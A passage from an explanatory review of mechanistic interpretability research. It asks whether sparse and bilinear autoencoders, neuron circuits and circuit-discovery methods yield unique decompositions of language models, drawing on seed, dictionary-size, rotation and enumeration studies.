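Recordings usually contain far more tokens and neurons than a fit has components, so researchers could easily check the Jennrich–Harshman conditions directly on the fitted components. The smallest angle between any two strength profiles would also be worth reporting, because a pair only a few degrees apart may be unique in theory but impossible to separate reliably.

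## Studies that decompose the same model many times

Most of the methods that researchers use to decompose language models have no uniqueness theorem. Researchers can still look for alternative decompositions by decomposing the same model again from a different random start or with a different setting. If the new parts differ from the first ones and fit equally well, the first decomposition was not unique.

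### Bilinear autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that reconstructs its input from an intermediate list of numbers, called latents. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, built one from a bilinear layer and trained it on a language model's activations. For an activation vector x, it reconstructs the matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains the products of all pairs of entries. Latent i computes

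zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix, and the reconstruction is z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … If we flatten every Wᵢ into a row of one large matrix W, and flatten X as well, the reconstruction becomes WᵀWX. A penalty encourages each latent to respond to few inputs. In the "atomic" version each latent uses a single squared direction, while a "composite" latent can combine several.

Two autoencoders can agree as wholes or latent by latent. To compare them as wholes, let A = WᵀW and compute

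similarity = 2 tr(AA′) / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) gave this definition for an earlier version. (The 2026 paper prints WWᵀ instead of WᵀW, but merely reordering the latents changes WWᵀ.) The other measure uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one so that the total similarity of the pairs is as large as possible, then scores how well the pairs match.

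Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. When the autoencoders differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15–50%, but the autoencoders as a whole agreed by more than 90% if their penalties were similar.

A small example shows how both can be true. Let one autoencoder have the latents x₁² and x₂², and another

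(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2

The matrices of the second pair are those of the first rotated by 45 degrees, so both autoencoders give the same reconstruction for every input and their overall similarity is 1. But each latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its best match, and a researcher would describe the first pair as measuring two separate coordinates and the second as measuring their sum and difference. With thousands of latents, a rotation can mix each one with so many others that hardly any have a close match.

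An atomic autoencoder could not make this particular change, because x₁² + x₂² is not the square of a projection onto one direction. The composite latents have more freedom, and they varied especially strongly in the experiments.

The agreement between whole decompositions is informative because two random subspaces would score far lower. Vectors in this model have 1,024 entries, so the symmetric matrices form a space of 524,800 dimensions, and two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces of it would score only about 1.6%. The disagreement between individual latents is harder to interpret because each penalty strength defines a different objective. Finding different latents at different strengths doesn't show that any single objective has several solutions.

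Changing only the random seed would be a better test. Dooms and Gauderis did this for whole autoencoders, which agreed by more than 99%, but they compared individual latents only across penalty strengths, where the scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. These scores understate the agreement because latents within an autoencoder overlap, which lowers the score. Even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8.

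### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs x itself. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed for the initial weights.

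Paulo and Belrose paired the latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents met this criterion, and only 30% did for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The criterion is fairly loose, since two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

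The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly with more runs. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight runs. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many runs one added.

Many unmatched latents seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the latent was active. Its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only one of these autoencoders would have had no sign that it lacked a latent found in the other run. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

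Overlap depended on the training recipe as well as on the language model. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents per token. ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence about how many decompositions the model's activations allow.

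High overlap can also be misleading. One study found that autoencoders from neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, matched well. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, which may explain some of that agreement.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Allowing a dictionary more entries could also change it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part splits into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

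The first test added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder (cosine similarity below 0.7 for GPT-2) tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing some information altogether. Latents with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice. Replacing the counterparts with these latents avoided the double counting.

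The second test trained another sparse autoencoder on the first autoencoder's decoder vectors. The new autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into parts including scientists, Germany and famous people. This shows that applying the same sparsity rule again can split the latent further, but it doesn't show that the network itself ever processes those parts separately.

Leask and colleagues also explain why a larger dictionary might combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one shape in one colour. A dictionary with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active per input. A dictionary with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active per input. Both reconstruct every input exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the nine combinations, even if the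 network computes colour and shape separately.

### Rotations between separately trained models

The studies so far decomposed the activations of one fixed model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) asked whether separately trained models differ mainly by a rotation of their token vectors. He tested this on copies of a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences and on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds.

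A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model failed on the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. McCann used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations, and applied it before using the autoencoder. This raised the share of variance explained to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This is plausible because a transformer can compute the same function with its token vectors rotated, and nothing would lead separate training runs to the same basis.

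However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features match. In the tiny transformer, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and only slightly more of the variance of the aligned activations. A more direct test is whether the same latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activations on the two models rose from at most 0.08 without the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, so a rotation accounts for part of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained.

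McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each model. In the middle layers, the decoder vectors' best cosine similarity across autoencoders averaged above 0.9, even without the rotation. This is surprising because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should reduce the best match among roughly 4,000 vectors to about 0.15. The match may be this high because the autoencoders started from the same random decoder vectors, which then changed little during training, in line with Paulo and Belrose's warning about Gemma Scope.

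A difference in basis cannot explain why two autoencoders trained on one model disagree, since their inputs are identical.

### Listing every candidate

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in their XOR network, so they didn't depend on an optimiser to find the alternatives. They accepted a circuit only if it gave the right answer on all the test data, and an interpretation of its neurons only if each neuron's activations split cleanly into the zeros and ones of a logic gate.

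They also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm. An explanation can therefore pass this kind of causal test perfectly without being the only one that does.

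Across many networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Networks that have to do more with the same neurons may therefore have fewer competing interpretations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

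Language models are far too large for such a list, but a researcher can examine one small group of neurons completely. The interpretability company Goodfire reported a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal changes the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected his own groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models instead of testing Goodfire's group, and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group.

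Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. He copied the neurons' activations from the first step, which asks for the main character, into the full question. A subset of neurons counted as sufficient if copying its activations made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The full groups of neurons were sufficient for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and random groups never were. Usually a few neurons were enough. Yavuz found two sufficient subsets with no neurons in common in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

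These subsets may be parts of one mechanism rather than rival mechanisms. The effects of single neurons were nearly additive, so a mechanism spread over twelve neurons could be strong enough for either half alone to change the answer. Consistent with this, disjoint subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases when the model's margin in favor of the right answer was small, compared with 4 of 13 when it was large. This comparison is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the data.

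Another of his experiments shows that comparing with random neurons can be an insufficient control. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had no effect. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

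### How analysis choices change a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (again indirect object identification) fixed. He combined published options for seven choices, including how to remove a component, which prompts to use and how to score a circuit, into 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit, meaning one that passed a threshold tied to the chosen score.

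A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about how large it was and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73% of all pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Of the seven choices, the score mattered most, but the statements still differed in 59% of pairs when it was held fixed.

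Differences in circuit size caused much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still differed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore agree more often than chance, but two analysts could easily report different layers.

Mahale found that pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would give. This rules out the possibility that the circuits are interchangeable copies of one mechanism in different places, but it also suggests that many of them are poor explanations. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues would have rejected nearly all of these. Mahale's results are strong evidence that ordinary acceptance rules are too loose, but weaker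 evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations.

### Why agreement and disagreement can both mislead

Runs can agree because the same error affects all of them. In the example with colours and shapes, every run with nine latents could find the same nine combinations, and the agreement would come from the sparsity penalty. Eigenvectors that recur across separately trained digit classifiers may likewise recur because they all depend on the same orthogonality rule. Agreement can also come from a measure that cannot give different results. All of Mahale's circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size.

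Even when a tensor's decomposition is provably unique, the optimiser can reach different fits from different starting points. This is why chemists run it many times and keep only the best fit. If they compared all the runs instead, they might conclude that the sample has no definite composition.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their autoencoders to local optima, and the increase in overlap with longer training supports this explanation. A local optimum can be worse than the best solution or exactly as good, and the decomposition is non-unique only in the second case. Studies that compare seeds should therefore report the losses alongside the overlap. If one run reaches a clearly lower loss, the others may have stopped too early. If two runs reach equal losses, a researcher could start each run from the other's solution and see whether it stays there.

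Some ambiguities would remain even with a perfect optimiser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Like compounds that keep the same ratio in every sample, such features cannot be separated by more runs, but texts in which only one of them occurs can help.

### The dispute over canonical parts

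One response to these results is to look for stronger constraints. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states, and that researchers should leave out a component only if they can show it has no causal role. Their experiments with several logic gates also suggest that fewer explanations fit when each has to cover more behaviour. Similarly, adding more conditions to a tensor can reduce the number of decompositions that fit, provided the components respond to those conditions differently.

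A stronger constraint helps only if the network satisfies it. Some researchers have trained two sparse autoencoders together and pushed them towards the same latents. This may well improve the dictionary, but their agreement is no longer evidence that the decomposition is unique, because the training objective rewarded it.

The other response is to stop asking which decomposition is true. Dooms and colleagues argue that if several autoencoders recover the same structure, researchers should choose the most interpretable one that still reconstructs well. Dooms and Gauderis add that people who work with linear models rarely insist on one basis, because their tools give the same results in every basis. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical parts exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

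This works well for questions about the whole subspace, because their answers don't depend on which latents are chosen. It works less well for explaining what a single latent does, which depends on that choice. Researchers can't always resolve this by choosing the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the options to one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

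Simplicity also depends on what one counts. In the example with colours and shapes, describing the data with the nine combinations takes fewer active latents, while the six separate features take less information. Naming one of nine equally common combinations takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, the same as naming a colour and a shape separately (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3), but the dictionary of combinations has three more vectors to store. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to suppress only blue squares needs a latent for that combination, while one who wants to suppress everything blue would do better with a latent for the colour.
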